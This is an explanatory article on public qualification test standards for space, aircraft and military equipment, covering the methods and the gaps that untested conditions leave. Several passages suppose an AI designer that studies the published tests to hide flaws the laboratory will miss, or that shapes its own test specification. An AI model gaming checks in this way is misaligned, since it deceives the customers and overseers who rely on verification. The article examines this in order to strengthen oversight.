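# Public test standards and what they tell a designer about untested conditions

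## What does passing a qualification test show?

Qualification testing exposes equipment on the ground to vibration, shock, heat, cold, vacuum, radio interference and similar stresses to gather evidence that its design will work where people intend to use it. Makers of aircraft, military and space equipment rely on it heavily because a fault in flight or in orbit is costly and often impossible to repair. The test methods are largely public. The US Department of Defense publishes MIL-STD-810 for military equipment. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, publishes DO-160 for airborne equipment and develops it jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. For spacecraft, the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations maintain ECSS-E-ST-10-03 through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). The current text is ECSS's *Space engineering Testing*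 (2022).

An AI system that designs such equipment could read these documents, as any engineer can, and might learn which conditions no laboratory will apply. Equipment with a flaw that appears only under those conditions could then pass qualification, and the flaw could show up in service. How serious this concern is depends first on what passing a test establishes.

DO-160 dates from 1975, and RTCA's *DO-160() Standards & Training* lists the 2010 edition, DO-160G, as current. RTCA expected to publish DO-160H in autumn 2026, though comments on the draft were still on the agenda of RTCA's *Ninety-Eighth Meeting Special Committee 135* (2026) at the start of September. MIL-STD-810, now at revision H with one amendment, is a different kind of document. According to ANSI's *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests*, the catalogue entry for that revision, it describes a process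 for arriving at test specifications and does not impose them. A manufacturer who advertises a product as "tested to MIL-STD-810" therefore tells the buyer very little unless the buyer also sees the test plan.

### From requirement to certificate

The customer for an electronics box that distributes power on a satellite is usually the company building the satellite. It states what the box must do and in which environments. Under ECSS rules, the supplier then derives a test plan and a test specification from the product requirements, and uses those to write a step-by-step procedure for the laboratory. The customer must agree to the tolerances on every test input. The supplier must also finish its development tests before formal qualification starts. It runs these tests on other hardware and may push them beyond the design range.

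A meeting called the test readiness review decides whether the test may begin. The product assurance manager of the organisation responsible for the test chairs it. Engineers and product assurance staff from all the parties attend, as does someone from the test facility. They review the approved specification and procedure, the calibration of the instruments, any faults still open, and whether the pass/fail criteria are complete. The facility's staff can then run the test under a quality and safety system that the customer must recognise. The customer has a right to take part in every phase.

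Engineers test all of the box's functions at the start and end of the programme, and the two sets of results should agree within the tolerances. They also run shorter functional checks before and after each block of environmental tests, so they can see which block caused any damage. After each test, a post-test review declares it complete and releases the hardware. A test review board then examines the supplier's report, the failures and the departures from procedure, and decides whether the test met its objectives. If something failed, a separate board decides how much testing to repeat.

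The closest thing to a certificate for a piece of satellite equipment is the verification control document, a running list of requirements in which the supplier closes each entry with evidence. If the supplier later changes the design, a configuration control board decides how much of the qualification to repeat.

The manufacturer of a box for an airliner needs approval from a public authority. FAA's *RTCA Document DO-160 versions D, E, F, and G* (2011), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, describes the steps. The manufacturer applies for a Technical Standard Order authorisation, the regulator's approval that an article meets the minimum standard for its type. Testing to DO-160 is one acceptable way to show environmental compliance, and applicants may propose others. On an Environmental Qualification Form, the manufacturer records the edition of DO-160 it used, the tests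 it ran and the equipment category, a coded set of test conditions, to which it qualified the box. The installer compares the form with the box's intended location in the aircraft. If the categories do not fit, the installer or the manufacturer may have to qualify the box again. The form matters more than the approval alone because an installer can learn from it which conditions the laboratory applied.

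### Qualification, acceptance and protoflight

Most of the argument about hidden flaws depends on the distinction between testing a design and testing an individual product, which ECSS draws in clause 4.5 of its standard. Qualification testing checks the design by providing evidence that equipment performs to its specification in the intended environments with a stated margin. The supplier carries it out on a dedicated unit, the qualification model, which may not fly unless the customer agrees. Acceptance testing puts every unit that will fly through a milder set of tests, meant to expose faulty workmanship and flawed material. Protoflight testing combines both purposes on the first flight unit, generally at qualification levels but for the shorter acceptance durations, so the project does not need a separate qualification model.

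Margin is the amount by which a test exceeds the worst conditions engineers expect in service. It can be a higher level, a wider range, a longer exposure or more cycles. For random vibration, for example, qualification tests run 3 decibels above the maximum expected spectrum, or about double the intensity, while acceptance tests run at the maximum expected spectrum itself.

Because of this division of labour, the design is tested hardest only once, on one unit. An electronics box, for example, normally has to undergo a shock test in qualification but not at acceptance, so every later unit relies on the qualification model's result. If qualification misses a design fault, the acceptance tests are unlikely to reveal it, because they are designed to find other kinds of fault.

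Engineers also adapt the programme to the product, which they call tailoring. For each type of equipment, a table in the European space standard marks each test as required, not required, or for the customer to decide. For electronics, the required tests include random vibration, swept-sine vibration and electromagnetic compatibility, while the customer decides on humidity, life and burn-in tests. Military practice goes further in the Department of Defense's *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests* (2000), revision F of MIL-STD-810, under which specialists profile the environments an item will meet over its whole life before they select and adjust test methods. The Department insisted that nobody apply the methods wholesale or as fixed routines.

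### What the laboratory does to the box

In a swept-sine vibration test, operators bolt the box to a shaker, a table that oscillates smoothly back and forth, and gradually raise the frequency. Each part of the box responds strongly at its natural frequencies, which the sweep reaches one after another. Operators run a gentle version of the sweep, called a resonance search, before the hard runs to find the main resonances. They can repeat it afterwards, and a change in a resonance's frequency suggests that something has loosened or cracked.

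Random vibration is closer to what a launch feels like. The noise of lift-off and the buffeting of the air excite many frequencies at once, and the shaker imitates this with an irregular motion that never repeats exactly. Since nobody can specify such a motion wiggle by wiggle, engineers specify its power spectral density (PSD), a curve that shows how the intensity of the vibration is spread over frequency. Its usual unit is g²/Hz, where g is the acceleration of gravity. If S(f) is the height of the curve at frequency f, the area under it gives the mean square acceleration:

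g_rms² = ∫ S(f) df

The square root of that area, g_rms, is the overall strength of the vibration. A margin of 3 decibels doubles the whole curve, which raises g_rms by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Two runs with the same PSD can have different accelerations at every instant.

A shock test reproduces sudden events, such as the firing of the small explosive charges that separate a rocket stage. To describe a shock, engineers imagine a set of oscillators, each a mass on a spring with its own natural frequency. They calculate how strongly each would respond to the shock and plot the results as a shock response spectrum. ECSS records the convention that each oscillator has an amplification factor of 10, equivalent to 5% of critical damping. The spectrum is an estimate of the shock's potential to do damage, and shocks that unfold quite differently over time can have the same spectrum.

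In a thermal vacuum test, operators put the box in a chamber, pump out the air and cycle the box between hot and cold extremes, holding it at each long enough for the temperatures of its inner parts to settle. The vacuum matters because air carries heat away and evens out temperature differences, so a component that stays cool enough on a laboratory bench can overheat in orbit.

In a radio-frequency susceptibility test, technicians direct radio energy at the box or feed it into the cables, step through a range of frequencies, and watch for malfunctions. DO-160G includes such tests, according to its scope statement in GlobalSpec's *Environmental Conditions and Test Procedures for Airborne Equipment*. The American military's tests are in MIL-STD-461, whose revision H came out on 17 April 2026, according to In Compliance Magazine's *MIL-STD-461H*. The box's operating mode during the test matters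 a good deal. The FAA notes that DO-160G requires equipment to operate in its most susceptible mode in all the environmental tests, while earlier editions required this only in the susceptibility tests. The box's designers are usually best placed to know which mode that is.

### What a pass covers

A pass shows that the tested unit, in the configuration and operating mode used, met its specification under the test conditions, in the order and for the duration they were applied. Any claim about the design is an inference from that unit to others built the same way. FAA offices may allow a broader inference, accepting old test data for a new article if the applicant shows in detail that the changes will not harm its environmental qualification.

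A pass is evidence about the conditions the laboratory actually applied, which can fall below the nominal curve. ECSS permits notching, which means reducing the vibration input around a resonance so that the test does not load the box beyond the level it was meant to prove. The practice is sound and needs the customer's approval, but a pass with a notch applies to the reduced level at those frequencies.

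The standards openly state limits on what a pass shows. EUROCAE (2025) describes the purpose of the DO-160 tests as determining performance in conditions "representative of those which may be encountered" in flight, and the FAA adds that nobody should take the standard as a measure of service life. The Department of Defense gives the plainest warning in the foreword to MIL-STD-810F. It says that many real stresses, whether single or combined, "cannot be duplicated practically or reliably in test laboratories", so users should not assume that an item that passes in the laboratory would also pass field or fleet trials. Part of the reason is that the tests aim to reproduce the effects of an environment on equipment rather than the environment itself, so each test depends on a judgement about which effects matter. The warning gives no failure rate, so a buyer cannot tell from it how often equipment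 that passes in the laboratory fails in service.

The service envelope, S, is the set of all conditions the equipment will meet in use, including storage and transport. The qualification envelope, Q, is the set of levels, durations, frequencies and combinations that the qualification tests cover. The untested regime is the part of S that lies outside Q. Because of the margins, Q extends beyond S in many directions, but it may still not contain all of S. For example, a laboratory may shake a box harder than any launch will and, a week later, heat it beyond anything it will meet in orbit, without ever shaking it while it is hot.

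### Three designers and one result

Designers with very different aims can each produce a box that passes the same tests. One designs to the requirement, treats the published tests as a minimum, and gives the box whatever strength its service demands, including strength that no test will examine. Another designs to the published test conditions, stiffens what the shaker will excite, and saves mass and money everywhere else. A tight budget can lead to this without any deceit, and so can an automated design search that uses a simulated qualification test as its score. A third designer wants a flaw to go unnoticed and reads the same documents to learn what the tests will miss.

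If a product's weaknesses lie in conditions the test does not cover, the laboratory result cannot be used to distinguish a designer who optimised for the test from one who hid the weaknesses deliberately. A designer who only optimises for the test leaves weaknesses in the untested conditions by chance, and many will do no harm. One who intends to hide them could choose conditions that the product is sure to meet in service.

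All of this also applies when the designer is an AI system, but the people who commission the design may then be unable to tell which of the three descriptions fits, because the system's account of its own reasoning is part of what they doubt. This is why physical testing matters for AI. A reviewer who checks a design by reading its calculations has to follow them and, at some point, believe them. A vibration test shows whether the box keeps working on the shaker without requiring that belief. It can also provide more evidence than a pass alone, because ECSS requires engineers to evaluate any unexpected behaviour for a trend towards failure.

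However, the check is less independent than it looks if the designer also helps set it up. The supplier writes the test specification and procedure. The expected vibration spectrum can come from a model's prediction or from measurement, and analysis determines which combinations of static load count as the worst. If an AI system did this work as well as the design, its reasoning would shape the test too, and the customer's engineers would have to judge for themselves at the readiness review whether the test conditions were right.

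## How much of the test can a designer read in advance?

A supplier's designers, or an AI system working for them, can learn about a coming test from the published standards and their own project's documents. The standards differ in how much they reveal. ECSS describes the tests on spacecraft equipment in detail, sometimes hour by hour, but sets most levels relative to an environment that changes from one satellite to the next. RTCA publishes the levels themselves in DO-160, where a manufacturer picks an equipment category and looks up the conditions. MIL-STD-810 describes how to derive levels from the life of the particular product and gives default values for programmes without their own data. Within a project, most of these differences disappear because the supplier receives the missing numbers as requirements and writes the test documents itself.

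### Spacecraft equipment: a public margin on a private environment

For each environmental test on a qualification model, ECSS gives a level, a duration and the number of times the laboratory must apply it, or names the companion standard that does. These are the entries that matter most to an electronics box:

| Test | Level | Minimum exposure | Tolerance on the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vibration | Maximum expected spectrum + 3 dB | 2 minutes on each of 3 axes | −1/+3 dB up to 1000 Hz, ±3 dB from there to 2000 Hz |
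| Swept sine | Limit load spectrum × a qualification factor | One sweep from 5 to 140 Hz at 2 octaves a minute, on each of 3 axes | ±10% |
| Shock | Maximum expected shock spectrum + 3 dB | 1 or 3 shocks on each of 3 axes, typically 20 to 30 milliseconds long | −3/+6 dB |
| Thermal vacuum | 5 °C beyond the acceptance limits, hot and cold | 8 temperature cycles | Up to 4 °C more severe, never milder |

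The limit load is the greatest load engineers expect during the equipment's life, and the qualification factor comes from a companion ECSS standard on factors of safety. Antennas, solar arrays and other items with large surfaces may instead undergo an acoustic test, in which loudspeakers or horns fill a chamber with noise 3 dB above the maximum expected spectrum for 2 minutes. The acceptance temperatures lie 5 °C outside the design range, and the qualification model has to work 5 °C beyond those, which is 10 °C outside the design range.

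The durations are minimums. A launch authority can require margins above 3 dB, and equipment built to fly more than once is tested with another 50 seconds of random vibration per axis for each additional flight.

ECSS specifies the humidity test most completely, and a designer who has read the clause knows the state of the chamber at nearly every stage. Operators warm the chamber to 35 °C over an hour, raise the relative humidity to at least 95% over the next hour and hold both for two hours. They then cool the chamber to 2 °C over two hours without letting the humidity drop, and hold it there for two more. After a second cycle, they blow dry air through the chamber for six hours. In the last cycle, at 90% humidity, they check that the box still works.

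The pass criteria are also public. After a sine or random run, the box's main resonances must have shifted by less than 5% in frequency and less than 20% in amplitude. A resonance counts as main if its effective mass is above 10%, which roughly means that more than a tenth of the box takes part in it.

A laboratory cannot hit the specified values exactly, so ECSS sets tolerances. Temperature and duration may deviate only on the severe side, so a run may last up to 10% longer than specified but may not end early. Vibration and shock have looser limits. Between 1000 and 2000 Hz, the random spectrum may fall 3 dB below its nominal value, which cancels the whole qualification margin at those frequencies. The same can happen at individual frequencies in the shock spectrum. ECSS limits the effect by requiring the overall g_rms to stay within 10% of nominal and half of the shock spectrum to lie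 above nominal. A designer knows these limits in advance but not where within them a particular run will fall, though operators will normally aim for the nominal value.

ECSS also prescribes the order of the tests. They follow the order in which the equipment meets each environment in flight, adjusted to reveal defects as early as possible, which ECSS sums up as "Test like you fly". The published order is a strong default, but a project may tailor it to the type of equipment, so an outsider could be wrong about parts of the sequence. Other parts hardly vary. For example, engineers check sealed equipment for leaks before and after its mechanical and thermal tests, and they run a resonance search before and after each hard vibration run.

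ECSS's qualification table lists 28 tests. For electronic equipment, ECSS requires 11 of them (marked "R"), leaves 16 to the customer ("X"), and does not require the acoustic test (a dash). A designer can settle many of the 16 without asking the customer. Five are pressure and leak tests, which are mandatory for electronics only if the box is sealed or pressurised. Another three are alternative ways to prove strength under load, and the project needs at most one of them, or none if the sine sweep already covers the load. Humidity testing is compulsory if the box can meet a relative humidity above 65% at any time in its life. The customer's judgement matters more for tests such as burn-in, a long run meant to bring out early failures, or the measurement of small vibrations that the equipment might pass on to a sensitive instrument.

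An outsider cannot get the expected environment from the standard, because that environment depends on the rocket, the satellite's structure and where the box sits. ECSS notes that spectra can differ between zones and between axes. The public rule is to double the expected spectrum, which an outsider does not have. A companion handbook, ECSS's *Space engineering Testing guidelines* (2022), helps a little because it includes a typical sine specification for the base of a spacecraft, a typical random vibration specification and worked examples of thermal vacuum profiles. A reader could use these to guess the general shape of a test for an unnamed mission, though probably not the level for one box.

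Unlike strangers, the box's designers know the expected environment, because they cannot design a bracket to survive a launch without knowing how hard the launch will shake it. They can add the published margin to that spectrum to get the test level. A customer who wanted to conceal the level would have to withhold the environment, which would make the design worse, or add a margin that the supplier does not know about.

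ECSS also leaves out what the box will be doing while the laboratory shakes and heats it. Functional tests must cover all operational modes, and their parameters must vary over the specified ranges and follow the sequences expected in flight. The details differ from mission to mission, so ECSS leaves them to the project's documents.

### A sine sweep, worked through

The published figures are precise enough to calculate how long the sweep will excite a given part of the box. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the number of octaves between 5 and 140 Hz is

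log₂(140/5) = log₂ 28 ≈ 4.8

and at 2 octaves a minute the sweep takes 2.4 minutes, or about 144 seconds.

Suppose a circuit board in the box has a resonance with a quality factor Q of 25, which means that at resonance the board moves about 25 times as much as the shaker table. Engineers often measure the width of a resonance by its half-power band, the range of frequencies in which the response is at least 71% of its peak. This band is f₀/Q wide, where f₀ is the resonance frequency. For Q = 25 it runs from about 0.98 f₀ to 1.02 f₀, and the sweep crosses it in

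t = (60/2) × log₂(1.02/0.98) ≈ 1.7 seconds.

For a given Q, the time the sweep spends on a resonance does not depend on the frequency f₀, because the sweep moves at a constant number of octaves per minute. It spends the same 1.7 seconds on a resonance at 30 Hz as on one at 100 Hz, completing about 50 cycles at 30 Hz and about 170 at 100 Hz. ECSS allows the sweep rate to vary by 5%, which changes the time by less than a tenth of a second.

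So the board spends a little over 1% of the sweep near its strongest response, once for each axis in which it responds. An electronics box does not normally go through the sweep again at acceptance. ECSS requires a sine sweep on flight units only for solar arrays, at 4 octaves a minute, which halves the time.

Random vibration loads the same board for much longer. The shaker excites all frequencies from 20 to 2000 Hz throughout the 2 minutes, so a resonance at 100 Hz goes through roughly 12,000 cycles on each axis. The individual fluctuations are unpredictable, but they largely average out over so many cycles. A designer therefore loses little by not knowing the exact motion, and can estimate the fatigue damage from the PSD.

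Q is the weak point in the calculation because it depends on damping in joints, screws and connectors, which is hard to predict before the hardware exists. If Q is actually 50, the time falls to about 0.9 seconds. The supplier can measure Q on development hardware before qualification begins. To find the stress as well as the time, the designer needs the limit load, which comes with the requirements.

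### Airborne equipment: levels by category

DO-160 leaves less for the project to fill in. According to Document Center's *RTCA-DO-160 › Environmental Conditions and Test Procedures for Airborne Equipment*, Edition G has 26 sections and three appendices and covers aircraft from light private planes to jumbo jets. Its tests include vibration, power input, lightning and electrostatic discharge. The European edition, ED-14G, has the same wording.

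DO-160 sorts its test levels into equipment categories. *An Overview of the EMC Requirements in RTCA/DO-160G*, a paper on the document's electromagnetic tests, uses the term for the test levels and limits. A manufacturer chooses categories to suit the part of the aircraft where the box will sit. In section 26, on flammability, Category C contains the requirements for the housings of electronic equipment. Anyone with a copy of DO-160 can therefore use the category code on an Environmental Qualification Form to look up what the laboratory was supposed to do. A designer can look up the same test before starting the design.

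Under the space standard, the shaking that a satellite box receives depends on a spectrum that engineers predicted or measured for that satellite. The DO-160 committee has already turned typical aircraft environments into standard conditions, so a designer can know them without data from a particular aircraft. The manufacturer also has some say in which conditions apply because it chooses the categories, although a box with undemanding categories will suit fewer places in an aircraft.

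These conditions are minimums, according to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 135 Environmental Testing* (2025). Aircraft manufacturers cite DO-160 in their own equipment specifications and can ask for more. Those specifications are commercial documents that an outsider may never see. The clearest example is high-voltage power for electric aircraft. RTCA reports that the industry has no published guidance on testing the power input of these systems, and that airframe manufacturers are developing internal guidance with nothing in common. A supplier to one of these projects can still read the test in advance, because the airframe manufacturer has to tell it what to build for, but an outsider cannot.

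RTCA sells DO-160 and offers a separate user guide, DO-357, with background on the procedures. The price might keep the text from casual readers and perhaps out of some AI training data, but a manufacturer that has to test to the document can still give a copy to whatever designs its equipment. The next edition should be easier to interpret, because the committee's terms of reference call for it to include the rationale behind the test requirements. The reasons for a test condition usually show which kinds of damage the committee had in mind.

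### Military equipment: tailored levels and defaults

Under MIL-STD-810H, specialists draw up a life cycle environmental profile that covers an item's life from factory to disposal, including the lorries and aircraft that carry it, the depots that store it, and the places and platforms where soldiers use it. Ideally, the test levels come from measurements on the actual vehicle or aircraft. If a programme has no measurements, the specialists can use default values from the standard's test methods.

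An outsider can read less of the test in advance if engineers have measured the vehicle's vibration, because the test level then comes from a file that only the project holds. If they had no time or money for that, the level probably comes from the public standard, which anyone can look up. Tailoring the test to measured vibration makes it more realistic and harder for an outsider to predict. It hides much less from the supplier, whose designers need the same measurements to build equipment that survives.

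The electromagnetic tests in MIL-STD-461 are more like those in DO-160, with published procedures identified by short codes. Knowledge of one standard also carries over to others. RTCA's committee is considering replacing a procedure in section 19 of DO-160 with one similar to the military test CS115. It also wants to align its requirements on susceptibility to audio-frequency interference with those of MIL-STD-461. Engineers welcome this because equipment for both markets would need fewer separate tests. A designer who has studied the military procedures would also find less that is new in the civil ones.

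### The documents that the supplier writes

A project's own documents specify most of what the public standards leave open. ECSS describes how this is done for space equipment, and the supplier has a large part in it.

The customer first selects the clauses that suit the product and the models the project will build, settles the entries marked "X", and then adjusts the detailed requirements for the chosen tests. This produces a new document, the project's own version of the testing standard. The supplier responds with a compliance matrix, a table showing which requirements it will meet. From then on, the supplier knows which optional tests the box will undergo.

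The supplier then writes the test plan, specification and procedure, each more detailed than the last. The test plan, which ECSS calls the assembly, integration and test plan, links each test to a hardware model, a specification and a procedure, and includes the schedule. The test specification sets out the conditions with their tolerances, the sequence, the instruments and the pass/fail criteria. One of its purposes is to show the customer the details of the test beforehand. The test procedure gives the expected result of each step and identifies the steps that quality assurance staff must witness. It also records the box's software version and the fixtures that will hold the box. If a computer runs the procedure, the supplier must document the listing well enough for others to check it against the specification.

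By the readiness review, the supplier's file also contains an approved plan of the measurement points and, where relevant, predictions of the results. Some teams will have rehearsed the test in the facility with the box in place. The supplier knows where the sensors will sit, which steps an inspector will watch and what reading counts as normal, because its own staff wrote most of this down. Someone who had read only the public standard could not know all of this.

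The arrangement makes sense because the people who designed the box know best how to run it safely, which connector is fragile and what a normal signal looks like. A laboratory working without their help might break a working unit or miss a faulty one, and ECSS forbids any combination of test set-up, level, duration and operating mode that could itself cause a failure. The customer must also agree to the plan and the specification.

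Some details of a test are settled too late for a designer to use. ECSS requires the agreed plan to be available no later than the readiness review of the test programme, by which time the qualification model normally exists. A sensor position chosen that week cannot influence a circuit board made months earlier. The designer receives the quantities that shape a design, such as the loads, temperatures and margins, much sooner. A supplier that drafts the test procedure after finishing the design can also, deliberately or not, write one that suits the design.

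A company that uses an AI system for design could keep the later documents away from it and have other people, or a separate system, write the procedures. That would hide the sensor positions and the witnessed steps, but much less about the loads. The design system could work those out from the required environment and the published margins, much as in the sweep example.

### How long the knowledge stays current

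A designer's knowledge of a test would lose value quickly if the standards changed often. They change slowly, and mostly in public.

ECSS issued its testing standard in 2002, replaced it in 2012 and revised it in 2022. The main changes logged for 2022 include clearer definitions of the thermal tests, new requirements for measuring very small vibrations and closer agreement with other ECSS standards on solar arrays and pressurised hardware. MIL-STD-810H dates from January 2019 and has had one amendment, in May 2022. Revision H of MIL-STD-461 came out in April 2026 and replaced a version from December 2015.

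DO-160 has been revised even more slowly. RTCA issued edition G on 8 December 2010. Change 1, in December 2014, accounted for material that RTCA had moved to a separate user guide. RTCA planned to publish edition H in March 2026, then postponed it to the autumn. RTCA (2026) counted more than 2,000 review comments, which led to improvements in all 26 sections. At the start of September 2026, comments on four of those sections were still on RTCA's agenda, and edition G was more than fifteen years old.

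A single test can take most of that time. In *New Flammability Test for Electronic Equipment*, Rehn and Anaya (2024) looked back on ten years of work on an alternative flammability test for electronic housings and asked their colleagues whether the project was still worth pursuing, given the methods already in use.

Revision is slow for reasons most engineers would defend. Manufacturers, laboratories and regulators all have to be able to work with a new test, and each has reasons to object to a poor one. To reach consensus, standards bodies also have to circulate drafts. EUROCAE announced the open consultation on the European text in November 2025, and RTCA accepted public comments on DO-160H until 16 January 2026. A designer who followed the process could study the proposed conditions months before they took effect, so revision is unlikely to cause much surprise.

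Publishing a new edition also does not immediately end the use of the old text. FAA (2026) lists a new advisory circular, AC 21-16H, to accompany DO-160H. The current circular, FAA's *RTCA Document DO-160 versions D, E and F* (2011), came out about six months after edition G and covers both that edition and earlier ones. Equipment qualified under those earlier editions remains in service, and its Environmental Qualification Forms still refer to the conditions in them. RTCA expects the user guide to edition H in September 2028, so for about two years designers will probably have the new tests without the full commentary on them.

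## What do the published tests leave out?

Standards bodies list some of the gaps in their tests, usually in a scope clause near the front of the document. A reader has to infer the rest by comparing the test methods with the conditions a product will meet in service. Neither task needs inside knowledge, but judging which gaps matter for a particular product takes experience.

### Subjects outside the scope

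The ECSS testing standard covers two levels of hardware, the individual box and the assembled spacecraft. Its scope clause excludes tests of anything larger, such as a satellite working with its ground stations. Since 2022 it has also expressly excluded features specific to constellations, in which many satellites work as a group. It excludes circuit assemblies, parts and components, as well as subsystems, which are groups of boxes with a common job such as supplying power. Stand-alone software, tests in orbit, launchers and ground equipment are also excluded.

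Other documents cover part of this list. Software has to meet two other ECSS standards, E-ST-40 and Q-ST-80. E-ST-31-02 covers heat pipes and similar devices that carry heat by evaporating a fluid. ECSS assumes that each engineering discipline's standards cover subsystem qualification where relevant, and notes that subsystem tests often check only functions. The scope clause lists no other document for constellations or parts, although ECSS covers electronic components elsewhere.

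An exclusion like this does little harm if somebody follows the reference. Trouble is more likely when two documents each cover part of the testing. One team can test a program thoroughly on a desktop computer while another tests the box that will run it in heat and vacuum. Both teams can have complete records even if nobody has run the program's rarer functions while the box was hot. ECSS requires tests on the assembled spacecraft, which should catch many such faults, but these come late in the project, when repairs cost more. In the standard's introduction, ECSS warns from experience that incomplete ground testing makes it more likely that problems will be discovered late and that failures will occur in orbit.

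### Limits within each test

Every test has a top level and a range of frequencies. For mechanical loads, the tests together cover the frequencies fairly well. Random vibration tests stop at 2000 Hz, for example, and the shock test covers part of the range above that. The levels are less certain because engineers set them by adding the margin to a maximum they have predicted, or measured on a similar vehicle. If that maximum is too low by more than the margin, the equipment will meet higher loads in service than it did in testing. Measurements on early flights can reveal the error, but by then some of the equipment is already in use.

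Tests are also very short compared with service. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about 15 times a day and usually passes through the planet's shadow each time, so it warms and cools more than 5,000 times a year. The eight temperature cycles of a qualification test equal about half a day in orbit. Engineers rely on harsher test cycles to make up for the small number. This works for damage that grows faster under greater stress, such as fatigue in solder joints, but less well for processes that depend mainly on time, such as a lubricant drying out. If the customer asks for a life test, it can cover some of these processes.

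A shaker normally moves along one axis at a time, whereas a launch shakes a box in all directions at once. Suppose the vibration in service has the same intensity W on each of three axes and the three motions are independent. A part that can move only along the diagonal, at equal angles to all three axes, then also receives intensity W. A laboratory run at 3 dB above the service level has intensity 2W on one axis, but only a third of that, 2W/3, acts along the diagonal. The part can therefore go through a run on each axis without ever receiving the full service intensity. Few real parts are oriented this way, since designers usually mount circuit boards parallel to the sides of the box. Where this matters, a project can use the MIL-STD-810 method for shaking with several exciters at once.

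A box with ten functions that can each be on or off has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 operating modes, and it can be in only a few of them during a two-minute vibration run. DO-160G's rule about the most susceptible mode helps only if someone has identified that mode correctly, and the mode most sensitive to heat may not be the one most sensitive to radio interference.

Projects usually test one qualification model to represent the whole design, which is very weak statistical evidence. If a tenth of all units built to a design would fail the test, the qualification model has a 90% chance of passing. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one unit in ten would fail, a laboratory would have to test 29 randomly chosen units and see them all pass, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Hardly any satellite project could afford that. Margins partly make up for the small sample, since a design that survives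 twice the expected vibration intensity can probably tolerate ordinary variation between units.

### Stresses that occur together

Most laboratory programmes apply stresses one at a time, but a helicopter radio in service may face cold, damp, vibration and low voltage all at once. These stresses can interact because material properties change with temperature. A rubber mount that absorbs vibration well at 20 °C, for example, may be too stiff to do so at −40 °C. The Department of Defense's warning in *MIL-STD-810F* also applies to these combinations.

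Testing every combination of conditions is difficult largely because there are so many. Suppose a laboratory wants to vary temperature, air pressure, humidity, supply voltage, vibration and operating mode. With five levels of each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. At one combination a day, testing them all would take almost 43 years.

A smaller plan starts from nominal conditions and changes one factor at a time. It needs one nominal run and four more for each factor, which makes 1 + 6 × 4 = 25. These runs include every level of every factor but not every pair of values. Six factors can be paired in 15 ways, each with 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, or 375 in all. For temperature and humidity, the plan covers the nominal pair, four other temperatures at nominal humidity, and four other humidities at nominal temperature. That is 9 of 25 pairs, or 36%, and none of them tests the box when it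 is both hot and humid. The plan covers the same share of values for every other pair of factors.

An orthogonal array is a test plan in which every level of one factor meets every level of each other factor equally often. For six factors at five levels, it covers all 375 pairs of levels in the same 25 runs. One such array numbers the levels from 0 to 4 and gives the first two factors all 25 combinations of levels a and b. The other four factors take the remainders of a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b after division by 5. The levels of any two factors determine a and b, so each pair of levels occurs in exactly one run.

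| Test plan | Runs | Pairs of values covered | Triples of values covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 25 | 135 of 375 (36%) | 260 of 2,500 (10%) |
| Orthogonal array for pairs | 25 | all 375 | 500 of 2,500 (20%) |
| Orthogonal array for triples | 125 | all 375 | all 2,500 |
| Every setting | 15,625 | all 375 | all 2,500 |

The 25-run array can still miss a fault that appears only when three factors take particular values at once. The calculation also ignores that some pairs are impossible, since a chamber cannot hold damp air and a vacuum at the same time, and that existing programmes do somewhat better than testing one factor at a time. A thermal vacuum test, for instance, combines temperature with low pressure.

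Method 520 of MIL-STD-810 tests airborne electronic and electromechanical equipment under temperature, altitude, humidity, input power and vibration acting together. According to a test laboratory's guide, *MIL-STD-810 Combined Environments Testing*, the method can reveal failures that the individual tests would miss. It does not replace those tests unless a project specifically tailors its programme to allow this, so a customer who wants combined testing will usually pay for both.

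Testing one factor at a time has practical advantages. Vibrating a box in a controlled climate requires a shaker joined to a chamber, which costs more than two separate machines and occupies both for the whole test. Failures are also easier to diagnose, because only one factor differs from nominal. When a box fails in a run of the orthogonal array, any of six values or 15 pairs could be responsible, and engineers need further runs to find out which. A failure in the twentieth run may also be due to wear from the first nineteen.

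### Radio altimeters and 5G

The radio altimeters on thousands of aircraft met their standards but were vulnerable to a condition that was not in those standards. A radio altimeter, also called a radar altimeter, measures height above the ground by sending a radio signal down and timing the echo. It works between 4200 and 4400 MHz, a band set aside for it worldwide. The echo can be as faint as −120 dBm, a thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. Autopilots use the reading to time when they raise the nose before touchdown, and systems that warn of terrain and other aircraft also depend on it.

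RTCA published the minimum performance standard for these altimeters, DO-155, in 1974, and EUROCAE followed with ED-30 in 1980. The FAA aligned its approval standard, TSO-C87, with them. None of these documents dealt with strong signals in neighbouring bands, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), a rule the agency proposed in January. FAA (2022), a safety bulletin, had already told operators that the later version, TSO-C87A, contained no criteria for compatibility with such signals. A receiver could therefore meet every requirement and still be disrupted by a powerful transmitter just outside its band.

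For decades this hardly mattered. *Radio Altimeter Technical and Policy Developments* (Hogestad, 2026) explains that the main signals in neighbouring bands came from satellites, and that ordinary receiver filters could reject them because they were no stronger than about −99 dBm per MHz at the Earth's surface. In March 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civil use of the American airwaves, opened the band from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz to high-power mobile services. A base station there can transmit 65 dBm per MHz. The increase was very large, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the first applies at the ground and the second at the transmitter.

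Engineers had raised the problem before the FCC decided. In October 2019 the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research group, sent the FCC preliminary laboratory results on how altimeters behave under such interference, in *Behavior of Radio Altimeters Subject to Out-Of-Band Interference* (2019). An RTCA task force formed in April 2020 later found a major risk of harmful interference on all types of aircraft, greatest at low altitude. SKYbrary's *Radio Altimeter Interference* compares the case to an earlier dispute, in 2011 and 2012, when American aviation groups objected that a mobile broadband company's signals could disturb satellite navigation.

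Anyone who read DO-155 after 1974 could have seen that it set no requirement for neighbouring bands. To know that the omission would matter, the reader also needed to know that powerful transmitters were coming, and the FCC's plans were public by 2019. In the terms used earlier, the qualification envelope Q stayed the same while the service envelope S grew. The old certificates were still correct about the conditions they covered, but those conditions were now a smaller share of what an aircraft would meet.

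#### Restrictions and retrofits

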